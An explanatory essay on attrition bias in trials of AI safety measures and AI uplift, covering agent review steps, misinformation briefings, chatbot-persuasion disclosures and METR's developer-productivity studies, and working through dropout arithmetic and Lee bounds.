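# Attrition bias in evaluations of AI safety measures: when those who struggle drop out

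## How dropout changes what a safety result means

Attrition bias is the error that arises when people leave a study before researchers measure the outcome, and those who leave differ from those who stay. The problem has long been known in medicine, education research and survey statistics. It also affects evaluations of AI safety measures, which are anything added to an AI system or its use to reduce harm, such as warnings, filters, approval prompts and restrictions on what the system will do. These measures require extra effort from people, and some who find the effort too great quit the study or turn the measure off. If an evaluator then averages over only the people who remain, the measure can look easier to live with, and often more effective, than it is.

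Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run trials of how access to AI changes what people can do. Their paper, *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, reports that policymakers and developers increasingly rely on the results of such trials when deciding what is safe to release. The median study discussed had 110 participants. If those participants were split into two equal groups, a dozen people dropping out of one would be more than a fifth of that group.

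### Who counts as missing

Attrition is the loss of people, tasks or answers between the start of an evaluation and its result. The retained sample is everyone still present when the researchers measure the outcome. The target population is everyone the conclusion is about, including those who dropped out.

An attrition rate depends on when counting starts. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of whether talking with an AI weakens belief in conspiracy theories, counts as attrition only those participants who passed every preliminary filter, began the treatment and gave no rating afterwards. By that definition, it lost just under 3% in each of its two studies. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a trial of warnings, recruited 2,361 people for its first study. Of these, 312 failed attention and bot checks, 36 left before random assignment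 and 21 left after it, so 1,992 remained. Together these losses come to 16% of recruits, but only the last 21, about 1% of those assigned, could have left because of their assigned group.

Low enrolment limits whom a result describes. Bethlehem (2020), in *Working with Response Probabilities*, compares official Dutch surveys, where around 60% of the people approached respond, with a 2006 web survey that some 170,000 volunteers completed out of 12.8 million adults. The worst possible error is more than ten times as large for the web survey. Attrition after assignment can do the same, and can also bias the comparison between the groups. By contrast, people who never signed up have not encountered the safety measure, so it cannot have driven them away unless the invitation described it, and in a randomised trial their absence shrinks both groups alike.

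Some participants stay in the study but don't use the measure. Eysenbach (2005), in *The Law of Attrition*, an article on internet health programmes, called this non-usage attrition and distinguished it from dropout attrition, where the researchers lose contact with the participant. Non-use can be very common. Of 19,607 casual visitors to MoodGym, an online depression course, 97 finished all five modules, compared with 41 of 182 participants in a formal trial where research assistants contacted them. Non-use pulls the measured effect below what the programme could achieve with proper use, while heavy loss of contact means nobody knows what happened to the people who left, as *Attrition Revisited*, a study of a web-based alcohol trial, points out.

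Sometimes a person who stops using an intervention automatically stops supplying data too. In *Investigating When, Which, and Why Users Stop Using a Digital Health Intervention*, participants could not open session 4 of a website without finishing session 3, so anyone who quit the programme supplied no further data. An AI product can easily work the same way. If the screen where users review the AI's actions also logs the results, a user who switches it off stops using the safety measure and disappears from the data.

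### A thousand users and a review step

Suppose a company adds a review step to an AI agent, a system that acts on the user's behalf. The user sees each proposed action and can block it before the agent carries it out. The company gives this step to 1,000 users, who each see the same number of bad proposed actions. 700 users handle the step well and catch 60% of the bad actions, while the other 300 struggle and catch 20%. Then 70 of the users who handle it well and 240 of those who struggle switch it off. That leaves 690 people using the step, of whom only 60 struggle with it.

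| Who is in the average | Calculation | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| The 690 who keep the step on | (630 × 60% + 60 × 20%) / 690 | 57% |
| All 1,000, had everyone kept it on | (700 × 60% + 300 × 20%) / 1,000 | 48% |
| All 1,000, if leavers catch nothing | (630 × 60% + 60 × 20%) / 1,000 | 39% |

All three figures are correct, each for a different question. The 57% figure measures how the step performs among people who keep using it. Eysenbach thinks results of this kind should be reported separately, because an average that includes many non-users understates what a programme does for its users. That seems fair, though the 690 may be careful people who would have caught plenty without any review step. To check, he suggests randomising the stable users again and taking the programme away from half of them.

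An employer who plans to make the step compulsory should use the 48% catch rate. That figure assumes that strugglers who cannot turn the step off would keep catching 20% of bad actions instead of starting to click "approve" on everything. Nobody has observed whether this is true. A company that plans to ship the step with an off switch should expect 39%. The 57% figure overstates the catch rate by about nine points for the employer and about eighteen for the company.

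The 39% comes from an as-assigned, or intention-to-treat, analysis, which compares everyone by the group they started in, whether or not they kept to it. Random assignment makes groups alike only at the start, and excluding people later can make them differ. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials of AI's effects on people, recommends as-assigned analysis as the main result, with an estimate for those who complied as a secondary check.

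This approach is difficult because it needs an outcome for everyone, including those who drop out. The company in the example has one, because if the review step is the only way to catch a bad action, a user without it catches nothing. In many studies the leavers' outcomes are unknown, and researchers have to fill them in. Eysenbach recommends assuming a negative or neutral outcome for every dropout and calls this the only chance of avoiding the bias. That claim goes too far, because treating leavers as failures is a guess, and if one group has lost more people than the other, the guess alone can create a difference between them. Researchers can use worst-case bounds and track down some of the leavers to see how much the result depends on the guess.

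### The size of the error

There is an exact expression for the gap between the retained sample and the whole population. Kim and Wang (2018), in *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference*, give it in this form:

**retained mean − true mean = covariance of outcome and staying ÷ share who stay**

"Staying" is 1 for a person who stays and 0 for a person who leaves. The covariance measures how much the outcome and staying vary together. It equals the average, over all people, of the outcome times staying, minus the product of their two averages.

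In the example, the true mean is 48%, the share that all 1,000 users would have caught had everyone kept the step. Multiplying each user's catch rate by 1 if they stayed and 0 if they dropped out, then averaging over all 1,000, gives 0.39. The average catch rate times the share who stayed is 0.48 × 0.69 = 0.3312, so the covariance between catch rate and staying is 0.39 − 0.3312 = 0.0588. Dividing that by the share who stayed gives 0.0588 / 0.69 = 0.085, the difference between 48% and the retained sample's unrounded catch rate of 56.5%.

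The dropout rate alone is therefore not enough to judge how biased a result is. Had 31% of each group left (217 capable users and 93 strugglers), 690 people would again have remained, and their catch rate would have been exactly 48%. Bethlehem reaches the same conclusion with a version of the formula that uses each person's probability of responding. The error disappears if everyone is equally likely to respond, or if responding is unrelated to the outcome. Otherwise it grows as the average probability of responding falls.

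More data of the same kind does not help either. A million users in the same proportions would produce the same 8.5 points of error, but the reported margin of error would be much narrower. Statisticians often rewrite the formula as a product of three terms: the correlation between outcome and staying, a factor that depends only on the share who stay, and the spread of the outcome. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), which takes this version from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, notes that it holds for any sample, however researchers obtained it.

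*Six Statistical Senses* (2022) applies it to election polling. A self-selected sample of 2.3 million potential US voters, about 1% of the electorate, estimated Donald Trump's vote share no more accurately than a simple random sample of about 400 people would have if they had all answered truthfully. A correlation of only about 0.005 is enough to cause this. In the review-step example, the correlation is about 0.69. By the same calculation, the 690 retained users are about as good a guide to the full thousand as five randomly picked users whose catch rates are known exactly.

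### Why the data are missing

Whether anyone can correct the error depends on why people left. Statisticians sort the reasons into three kinds, whose standard names are not very helpful.

Data are "missing completely at random" when the cause of the loss is unrelated to anything the study measures. Such loss shrinks the sample without biasing it, as the What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews US education research, notes in *Assessing Attrition Bias*. The second study in *Just the Facts* comes close to this. Of its 26 dropouts, 8 left after their first call to the AI system failed, so they never received an AI message, and a technical fault like that presumably has little to do with what a participant believes. But even excluding everyone whose first call failed, attrition was 3.72% in one condition and under 1% in the other two, so some of the remaining loss was probably related to the condition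 itself.

Data are called "missing at random", confusingly, when leaving depends on people's traits but the researchers know those traits for everyone. Sverchkov's *Testing Bias of Mean Estimates Due to Not Missing at Random Nonresponse* defines it as response that does not depend on the outcome after accounting for the known information. Suppose the company had tested every user's skill beforehand, and leaving was random within each skill group. Each of the 60 remaining strugglers could then count as five people, since 300 had started, and each of the 630 remaining capable users as 1.11. The weighted average would again be 48%.

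The hard case is data "not missing at random", where leaving depends on the outcome itself even among people with similar records. Suppose the 240 strugglers who left were the worst of the strugglers and would have caught 10%, not 20%. The overall catch rate would have been 45.6% if everyone had stayed, but the weighting would still give 48%. Either way, the company's records would show 60 strugglers with a 20% catch rate and 240 with no result. Sverchkov warns that the assumption that data are missing at random often fails in practice for this reason. I expect it to fail often with safety measures, because people often leave after a bad experience with the measure, and a skill test taken in advance captures only part of that.

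In a trial with two groups, different dropout rates, called differential attrition, are the obvious warning sign of bias, but results can still be biased when the rates are equal. For example, two designs of the review step might each catch 48% if everyone kept using them, and each lose 31% of their users. If the first loses mainly users who struggle and the second loses users evenly, the first will catch 57% among those who stay and the second 48%, entirely because of who left. This is selective attrition, meaning loss that depends on traits or experiences linked to the outcome, whatever the dropout rates. In the What Works Clearinghouse model, when 40% of each group is missing and staying is more strongly correlated with the outcome in one group than in the other (0.71 versus 0.45), a treatment with no effect appears to have an effect of 0.17 standard deviations.

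### Eyeliner and gun rights

Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, showed that dropout can produce absurd results. When they ran standard social psychology tasks with paid online participants, between 30% and 50% quit. They then ran experiments and looked at the results for only the people who finished. In one, recalling a few happy events seemed to take considerably more effort than recalling many. In another, imagining putting on eyeliner seemed to make people lose weight.

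Collins reports in *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, a magazine article on the work, that participants who wrote about eyeliner weighed around 23 pounds less than those who wrote about aftershave. Many people had quit when they saw the task, and women made up 43% of those left in the eyeliner group, compared with 30% in the aftershave group. This explains why the eyeliner group weighed less, but probably not the whole difference. Even if women weighed 40 pounds less than men on average, a 13-point difference in the share of women would shift the group's mean by only about five pounds. The rest would have to come from chance or from other differences between the people who stayed.

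The more worrying experiment had a believable result. Zhou and Fishbach asked 198 people for their position on gun control, had half of them write an explanation of it, and then asked again. Explaining one's view appeared to reduce support for gun rights, but 36% of the writing group had dropped out, most of them opponents of gun control, while nobody had left the other group. A reader who saw only the final averages would have had no reason to doubt them. In a further experiment, Zhou and Fishbach halved attrition by telling people how much quitting harms a study and having them type out a promise to answer open-ended questions, which they call a partial remedy.

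### Which way the error points

When the people who struggle with a task drop out, the task looks easier than it is. This makes a safeguard look better if the task is to use it, as with the review step, and weaker if the task is to break it. If the same thousand people were testers trying to get past a filter, and the catch rates were their success rates, the testers who persisted would succeed 57% of the time, compared with 48% if all thousand had continued. The measured rate is higher because the testers who give up are mostly the ones the filter was stopping.

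Dropout makes the effect of AI look smaller if the strugglers leave the control group, which works without AI, and larger if they leave the AI group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gets this backwards in an example where the control participants who find the tasks hardest drop out. It concludes that the more skilled control group left behind inflates the apparent effect of AI, but a more skilled control group narrows the gap between the groups. The direction matters for safety because seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed examined in some way whether AI could help an attacker. If the weakest control participants quit such a trial, the AI looks less dangerous than it is.

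The rule also assumes that the people who leave would have done badly, but sometimes they are the conscientious ones. *Data Replicada #6* (Joe and Leif, 2020), a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, describes a replication of a consumer study in which some participants wrote about three times when resources were scarce and others wrote about three things they had done the previous week. Many more people quit the scarcity task. Joe and Leif's explanation is that honest participants left because they could not think of three true examples, while careless ones typed anything and collected their pay. Careless answers made up 23.4% of the remaining scarcity group and 11.1% of the other group, which was enough to produce a statistically significant effect, though there was no sign of it among the careful participants. The original researchers replied that the share of poor answers in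 their own data did not differ between the groups.

A review step could lose people in the same way if users who read every proposed action tire of it more than users who approve everything unread. The remaining users would then catch fewer bad actions than the full group, and the step would look worse than it is. Joe and Leif tried to prevent this kind of dropout in a new study of 2,101 people. They warned a randomly chosen half about a tedious vowel-counting task and had them do it before assigning them to a writing task, hoping that careless participants would quit or fail at that point. Attrition fell sharply, but many more people still quit the scarcity writing task than the other writing task, and Joe and Leif called the results inconclusive.

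## Training people to resist AI misinformation: participants who quit during the lesson

A lesson on spotting misinformation takes more effort than reading a one-line warning, and some participants leave before it ends. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested such a lesson in a randomised trial whose final analysis included 749 US adults. They also report when the other participants left, so readers can work out how much the dropout could have changed the result.

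### Five briefings and twenty claims

The lesson draws on 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers reviewed between 2019 and 2024. Guo and colleagues sorted the persuasion tactics in those claims into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority, appeals to fear and conspiracy theories. They reason that a new falsehood may spread before anyone has checked it, but it relies on old tactics that people can learn to recognise.

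In July 2026 they recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned each person to one of five briefings:

- no briefing at all;
- a short reminder that a persuasive style doesn't make a claim false;
- an accuracy prompt, which asks people to consider whether a claim is accurate to the best of their knowledge;
- a strategy briefing, which explains the 13 groups, how common each is and which ones tend to appear together, then has people practise on three claims with feedback;
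- the full briefing, which is the strategy briefing plus the reminder.

Everyone then rated 20 claims about recent events for believability, from 1 to 7, and explained each rating in writing. Seven of the claims were true, and an AI model had generated the 13 false ones. The main outcome was the "discernment gap", a person's average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones. Someone who gives true claims a 5 and false claims a 3 has a gap of 2.

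The average gap was 2.05 with no briefing and 2.28 with the full briefing. The difference of 0.23 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.58, so the trial did not establish that the full briefing improves judgement overall. The result was more encouraging for claims on topics that participants called unfamiliar, where the difference was 0.42 (0.03 to 0.80). Belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, which is why the title refers to not breeding cynicism.

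### Where people left

Of the 851 people who began the survey, two left before random assignment and 91 left after it. Guo and colleagues excluded nine of the 758 who submitted answers, mostly for rushing, giving nearly every claim the same rating or entering through a leaked link. The 840 entrants in the table are the 749 who remained and the 91 who left after assignment.

| Briefing | Entrants | Quit before rating a claim | Quit later | Finished | Reflection score (out of 5) |
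|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 169 | 11 | 3 | 155 (92%) | 3.02 |
| Reminder only | 169 | 11 | 3 | 155 (92%) | 3.16 |
| Accuracy prompt | 165 | 10 | 1 | 154 (93%) | 3.14 |
| Strategy briefing | 168 | 25 | 3 | 140 (83%) | 3.40 |
| Full briefing | 169 | 17 | 7 | 145 (86%) | 3.32 |

In the two groups given long briefings, 15% of participants quit, compared with 8% in the other three groups, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0006). Of the 91 people who quit, 74 left at the briefing stage, before rating any claims. Some would have left whatever they had to read, since 11 people quit at that point in the group with no briefing. But 42 people quit at that stage in the long-briefing groups, compared with about 21 expected at the rate of the other three groups.

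Pay may have contributed to people quitting. Everyone who finished received $7.50. The median finisher took 26 minutes with no briefing, earning about $17 an hour, and 33 minutes with the full briefing, earning about $14 an hour.

The last column of the table shows average scores on a five-question cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people check the first answer that comes to mind. People who finished the long briefings scored somewhat higher, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and dropout cannot explain all of them. The full-briefing group had ten fewer finishers than the no-briefing group. Even if those ten would have got every question wrong, removing ten such people from the no-briefing group would raise its average only from 3.02 to 3.23, still below the full-briefing group's 3.32. The rest of the difference must come from chance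 or from the lesson, which people took before the test.

If the ten who left had averaged two right answers, their leaving would have raised the average by 0.07, far too little for a test on 150 people per group to detect. A non-significant result therefore doesn't mean that the same sort of people stayed in each group. The scores are still a useful clue, because they lean in the direction that would make the lesson look more effective than it was. People who do well on reflection tests tend to be better at telling true news from false, so a group that has lost its less reflective members will have a larger discernment gap even if the lesson taught them nothing.

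Ten people could change a result even in a trial of this size, because one of the secondary results depended on just three. The full briefing raised the chance that a participant rated a true claim above a false one from 76% to 80%, with a p-value of 0.047. Guo and colleagues rightly left out three people who had come in through the leaked link with fake Prolific IDs. When they were included, the p-value was 0.20.

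### Trimming ten people

Guo and colleagues calculated Lee bounds to see how far the dropout could have distorted the main result. Lee (2008) developed the method in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* to find out whether a US job-training programme raised wages. Only people with jobs have wages, and the programme changed who had a job, so comparing employed people in the two groups would have meant comparing different sorts of people. The misinformation trial has the same problem if the lesson affected who finished the survey, because outcomes are available only for those who did.

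The calculation begins with the finishers, 145 of 169 in the full briefing and 155 of 169 in the no-briefing group. Random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, so if the no-briefing group had received the full briefing instead, about 145 of its members would have finished. Its 155 finishers therefore consist of roughly 145 people who would have finished either way and ten who would have quit if they had been given the lesson. The full-briefing group has already lost its own equivalent of those ten. A fair comparison would take them out of the no-briefing group too:

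**share to trim = (155/169 − 145/169) ÷ (155/169) = 10/155 = 6.5%**

Nobody knows which ten they are, so the method calculates the average twice, first without the ten finishers with the largest discernment gaps and then without the ten with the smallest. The trimmed averages below follow from the bounds Guo and colleagues published.

| Removed from the no-briefing group | Its average gap | Full-briefing average | Difference |
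|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.05 | 2.28 | +0.23 |
| The ten with the largest gaps | 1.85 | 2.28 | +0.43 |
| The ten with the smallest gaps | 2.23 | 2.28 | +0.05 |

The bottom row shows the case where the people who struggled quit. The averages imply that those ten people had gaps slightly below zero, so they found the false claims a little more believable than the true ones. If the lesson drove away people like them, about four-fifths of its apparent benefit comes from their absence.

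The range from +0.05 to +0.43 accounts for the missing people but not for chance in who joined the trial. A method by the economists Imbens and Manski accounts for both and gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to +0.76, about 50% wider than the ordinary interval. Guo and colleagues conclude that unequal dropout alone cannot reverse the sign of the effect. This is correct under their assumptions, but only modestly reassuring, because the trial had not established the sign in the first place.

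The paper gives bounds for the overall results but not for the unfamiliar claims, where the evidence for the lesson is strongest. As a rough estimate, if scores follow a bell curve, cutting 6.5% from one end moves the average by about 0.14 standard deviations. In the worst case, that would reduce the difference on unfamiliar claims from 0.42 to about 0.2, and the confidence interval, which only just excluded zero, would then include zero.

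The finding about cynicism is more robust, but dropout could still affect it. Belief in true claims counted as unchanged if the trial could rule out a shift of more than 0.3 standard deviations, and for the full briefing it ruled out anything above 0.19. Adding the worst-case 0.14 gives 0.33, just over the limit. This worst case is unlikely because it requires the ten people who quit to be the ten with the most extreme views of true claims.

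A large effect can remain clear under Lee bounds when only a few per cent of participants have to be trimmed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments that lost between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants after treatment, with unequal losses across conditions in two of them. The bounds on the AI's advantage over human persuaders still stayed above zero. The lesson's effect was small, and its evaluation required trimming a larger share of participants.

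### If the lesson keeps some people in

All of this assumes that anyone who finished with the full briefing would also have finished without it, which statisticians call monotonicity. This seems plausible because the lesson adds several minutes of work for no extra pay. Among people who rated at least one claim, 95% of the full-briefing group finished, compared with 98% of the no-briefing group, so there is also no sign that the lesson kept people going once they had started rating.

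Still, nobody can check the assumption directly, as Lee acknowledges, because each person receives only one briefing. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) notes that the assumption requires all subjects to respond in the same direction, and *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) warns that this can be a strong assumption even among people who share the same recorded traits.

Suppose five of the 145 finishers in the full-briefing group stayed only because the practice exercise interested them, and would have got bored and quit if asked to rate twenty claims with no introduction. Then only 140 of the 145 would have finished in either group. The calculation should have removed those five, along with fifteen people from the no-briefing group instead of ten.

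Lee describes an approach by Zhang and Rubin that drops the assumption and trims both groups more heavily. Fourteen people quit the no-briefing group, so the lesson could have kept at most about fourteen people who would otherwise have left. That leaves at least 131 people in the full-briefing group who would finish either way, so the approach trims 14 of the 145 in that group and 24 of the 155 in the no-briefing group. Guo and colleagues did not report this version, but the resulting range would almost certainly include zero. Removing the bottom ten from the no-briefing group already lowers the difference to 0.05. Removing another fourteen there, and the top fourteen from the full-briefing group, would push it below zero unless scores hardly varied.

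Monotonicity matters even more when two groups lose the same number of people. Lee bounds trim according to the difference in dropout rates and rely on monotonicity to rule out other differences in who drops out. In the earlier example of two review steps with equal dropout, they would trim nobody and leave the bias uncorrected.

Another limit concerns whom the bounds describe. They apply only to people who would finish under either briefing, here about 86% of entrants. The other 14% include everyone who found the lesson too much, and the trial cannot say what it would have done for them. (Worst-case bounds can cover everyone, but they are usually far wider.)

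### Consent revoked

More information about the quitters could have narrowed the range. Lee illustrates this with workers who earn either a high wage or a low one. If researchers know nothing else about the workers, the worst case is that everyone they trim is a low earner. But if a trait recorded at the start perfectly predicts each worker's wage, and the same share of each type is missing, researchers can trim that share within each type without changing the average. Real traits predict less well, so they narrow the range but don't reduce it to a single number.

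Guo and colleagues could not do this because they asked for demographics at the end of the survey, after the quitters had left. Prolific has its own demographic data, including the political affiliations of people who later quit, which the trial had used to fill recruitment quotas. But 86 of the 91 quitters had "returned" the study, Prolific's term for withdrawing. According to Prolific's help pages, the file that researchers download shows "CONSENT REVOKED" in place of these people's details.

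The company advises researchers to put any crucial demographic question in their own survey. If Guo and colleagues had asked such a question before random assignment, they would have had an answer from everyone in the trial, provided that the consent form let them keep answers from people who withdrew. Political leaning alone would not have helped much. Among finishers who had no briefing, the average gap was 2.44 for Democratic-leaning participants and 1.80 for Republican-leaning ones, but individuals within each party differed from one another by much more than the two averages did.

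Asking participants to rate a few claims before the lesson would have been more useful, because those ratings measure the outcome itself. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) similarly asked people how strongly they believed a conspiracy theory about an attack on a political figure before assigning some of them to a conversation with an AI that argued against it. When they surveyed participants from their first experiment again two months later, they could estimate how likely each kind of person was to return and give more weight to the kinds who seldom did. The results held up under this weighting. Early questions make a survey longer and may prompt people to think harder about what follows, but they do so equally in every group.

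### Shorter messages, smaller losses

Two other trials from 2026 tested messages that take seconds to read. In both, people talked with a chatbot that was trying to change their political views. Both trials found that reading a message beforehand cut the chatbot's influence roughly in half.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* tested a general warning that AI models can follow instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. In the second of its two studies, another group saw the same warning and also learned which way the chatbot would argue. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared no disclosure, a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and the same label plus the chatbot's persuasive goal and instructions. The label alone made practically no difference, but adding the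 goal and instructions reduced the chatbot's effect on attitudes from 12.6 to 6.3 points on a 100-point scale.

| Trial | Control group | Shorter message | Longer message |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-literacy warning, second study | 7.9% lost | 10.3% (general warning) | 11.6% (warning plus direction) |
| Persuasive-intent disclosure | 6.3% lost | 8.2% (AI label) | 8.1% (label plus intent) |

In the warning study, more participants dropped out when the message was longer. The difference in dropout between the longer-warning group and the control group was close to statistically significant (p = 0.064). Orchinik and Rand, who ran the study, argue that attrition is unlikely to explain their findings, because the pooled effect hardly changes when they leave out the longer warning (a reduction of 46% instead of 48%). That check still includes the general warning from the same study, which also lost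 more people than the control group. Their first study is better evidence, because it lost about 1% of participants in both groups and the general warning clearly reduced persuasion there too.

The second study's result is more fragile on its own. Dropout differed by 3.7 percentage points between the groups, so Lee's method would trim about 4% of the control group. If those people's attitude changes differed from everyone else's by 25 points on average, removing them would move the control group's average by one point. The longer warning reduced attitude change by 3.5 points, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 6.93, so a one-point shift toward a smaller effect would bring zero inside the interval. Dropout could also have made the effect look smaller than it was. If the warning made some people so suspicious of the chatbot that they left, the results exclude the people it protected best,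 and the true effect is larger.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr give more detail about when people left. Of the 1,025 participants who reached a disclosure card, five quit while it was on screen and ten more quit after it but before the chat began, about 1.5% in total. Ten of the fifteen were in the group with the longer card, which may hint that the disclosure put people off, but the numbers are too small to tell. Total losses were almost the same for the two cards, and the differences between the three groups were well within what chance would produce (p = 0.39).

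Comparing these figures with the 15% who dropped out of the long briefings doesn't show that short measures keep people, because the studies differ in their tasks, countries and recruitment, which can affect dropout more than the measure does. Dropout differed even between the control groups in the two warning studies, which saw no warning and lost 1.2% and 7.9%. The comparison within the misinformation trial is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to their groups. In that trial, the reminder and the accuracy prompt, both short, lost no more people than no briefing did.

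This has plausible explanations, though neither trial tested them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr held people on the disclosure card for at least ten seconds, which leaves little time to get bored, and a card has no exercises to get wrong. Guo and colleagues point out that a shorter briefing might also teach less, and in their trial neither of the short texts detectably improved judgement. They suggest comparing the lesson with a placebo briefing of the same length, which would separate the effect of what people learn from the effect of the time they spend. It might also make the dropout rates more equal, though different people could still leave each group.

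### Nobody chose to take part in the lesson

All of these trials paid participants and showed them the measure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also required at least two rounds of conversation with the chatbot, and they note that in a real campaign people could ignore it or leave sooner. A disclosure might stop some people from starting the conversation, which would protect them more than the trial shows. Others might dismiss the card without reading it and get no protection. Low dropout in a paid study is weak evidence of how many people would do either.

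It is easier to estimate how much low uptake reduces the lesson's benefit. If the full briefing adds 0.23 points for those who finish it and nothing for those who quit, its average benefit at the trial's dropout rate is 0.20 points. If nine in ten unpaid users quit, the average would fall to 0.02. Dropout that high is plausible, since MoodGym lost an even larger share of its casual visitors.

Simulated participants cannot settle this either. Guo and colleagues also gave the briefings to a language model that answered as 50 different US adults, and the full briefing widened its discernment gap by 1.29 points, more than five times the estimate for people. Every simulated adult rated all 280 claims under every briefing. A simulation like this has no dropout, so it can't be used to estimate how many real people would finish the lesson.

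Field studies can measure uptake, but they have trouble finding out what happened to the people they reached. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) ran a 30-second video about emotional manipulation as an advertisement on Twitter/X. They split a list of 967,640 users between that video and an unrelated one, and found no meaningful change in what people posted. They estimate that only about 7.5% of the users on the list could have seen an advertisement, largely because the platform's privacy rules limited which of them it targeted, so the result is little evidence of whether the video works or whether people would choose to watch it. The researchers then advertised a follow-up survey to 200,000 of the users to test whether those shown the video were better at recognising manipulation, but received only 68 valid responses.

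## Experiments that ask people to go without AI: participants who decline

Some safety measures restrict the use of AI. A company might keep AI tools away from its most sensitive code, or a government might suspend access to a model. Researchers can estimate how much such a restriction would hinder work by asking people to work without AI and comparing the results with work done using AI. The same comparison helps to show how much AI speeds up AI research, which matters for safety because AI that helps to build better AI could leave less time to prepare for dangerous systems.

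The people who would find it hardest to go without AI are the most likely to decline to take part. Without them, the experiment underestimates both the burden of the restriction and the speed-up from AI.

### Two experiments with programmers

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, has run this comparison twice with experienced open-source developers. The first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), paid 16 developers $150 an hour to complete 246 tasks from their own projects. The developers listed the tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

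METR began a second trial in August 2025, after many developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported the results in February 2026. The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% slower | 2% to 39% slower |
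| Second trial, returning developers | 18% faster | 38% faster to 9% slower |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% faster | 15% faster to 9% slower |

Both later intervals include zero, so on these figures alone AI might have made no difference. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because the trial was missing developers and tasks that AI would have helped most.

### Refused, withheld and unfinished

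Some developers declined to join METR's later trial. METR found that a growing share did not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. One developer from the first trial wanted to help but replied, "I really like using AI!" Only ten of the original 16 developers returned, so the returning group may already lean towards people who minded the restriction less.

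Others joined but withheld tasks. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR they had left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Finally, some developers submitted tasks and then left them unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI. One developer completed none of the tasks they had to do without it.

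Random assignment does not correct for any of these losses. Some developers refused to take part and others withheld tasks before assignment, so the comparison covers only developers who would accept the restriction and tasks they were willing to risk having to do without AI. Unfinished tasks are a more serious problem because they drop out after assignment, mostly from one condition, so the two sets of tasks are no longer alike.

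Suppose developers are assigned ten tasks with AI and ten similar tasks without it. In each group, nine tasks take 2 hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. If developers finish everything, the average is 2 hours with AI and 3.8 without, so AI cuts the time by 47%. If they abandon the long task whenever AI is off limits, the average for completed tasks is 2 hours in both groups, and AI appears to save no time.

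Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so researchers can check whether the unfinished tasks were the ones developers expected AI to speed up most. They can't do this for withheld tasks, which have no forecasts.

In the first trial, unfinished tasks were less of a problem. Developers had promised to complete everything, and they failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it. Among developers who finished all their tasks, the slowdown was 21%, close to the main result. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, 11 of them because the tasks proved too hard. The developers said the lack of AI was not what made these tasks seem too hard, and Becker and colleagues found no sign that it was when they reviewed the tasks.

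### The pay cut

METR cut the hourly rate from $150 to $50 between the two trials, so lower pay could also explain the refusals. METR thinks developers' higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that the lower pay probably contributed. Expectations and pay changed together, so the results cannot show how much each mattered.

A pay cut can discourage developers most from submitting the tasks on which AI would save the most time, because hourly pay compensates them for the extra time a task takes without AI. For example, if a developer values their time at $100 an hour and a task would take 18 hours longer without AI, those extra hours leave them $900 better off at $150 an hour and $900 worse off at $50. If low pay only drove away developers with better-paid work, there might be less bias, because the missing people might gain no more from AI than those who stayed.

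*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes two workplace trials that each lost around 25% of participants. The researchers blame holidays, the participants' other work, and the fact that they could not pay people for finishing.

The pay cut makes METR's two trials harder to compare, but it does not account for the improvement. If the missing tasks were mostly ones that suited AI, their absence made AI look less helpful in the later trial. METR concludes that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

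### How much a minority can matter

METR says the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. That limits the bias, but even a small share of missing tasks can matter if AI would have helped with them a great deal. The error equals the share of tasks that are missing multiplied by the difference in AI's average effect between those tasks and the rest.

Suppose developers withheld a fifth of their tasks and AI would have halved the time those took. (These figures are invented.) If AI saves 4% on the remaining tasks, the average saving across all of them is:

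**0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50% = 13.2%**

The trial would have found less than a third of the true gain. This calculation assumes that every task takes equally long. If the withheld tasks would take twice as long by hand as the others, they account for a third of all the hours worked without AI, and the saving in total hours is about 19%.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) argues that researchers should report the saving in total hours because that is what managers want to know. The choice of measure affects the result even when no tasks are missing. Lijo finds a slowdown of 19% or 24% in the data from METR's first trial, depending on the kind of average. He also calculates that AI could have helped on between 3% and 82% of those tasks. The range is wide because developers did each task only once, with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. An average slowdown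 is therefore compatible with large savings on some tasks.

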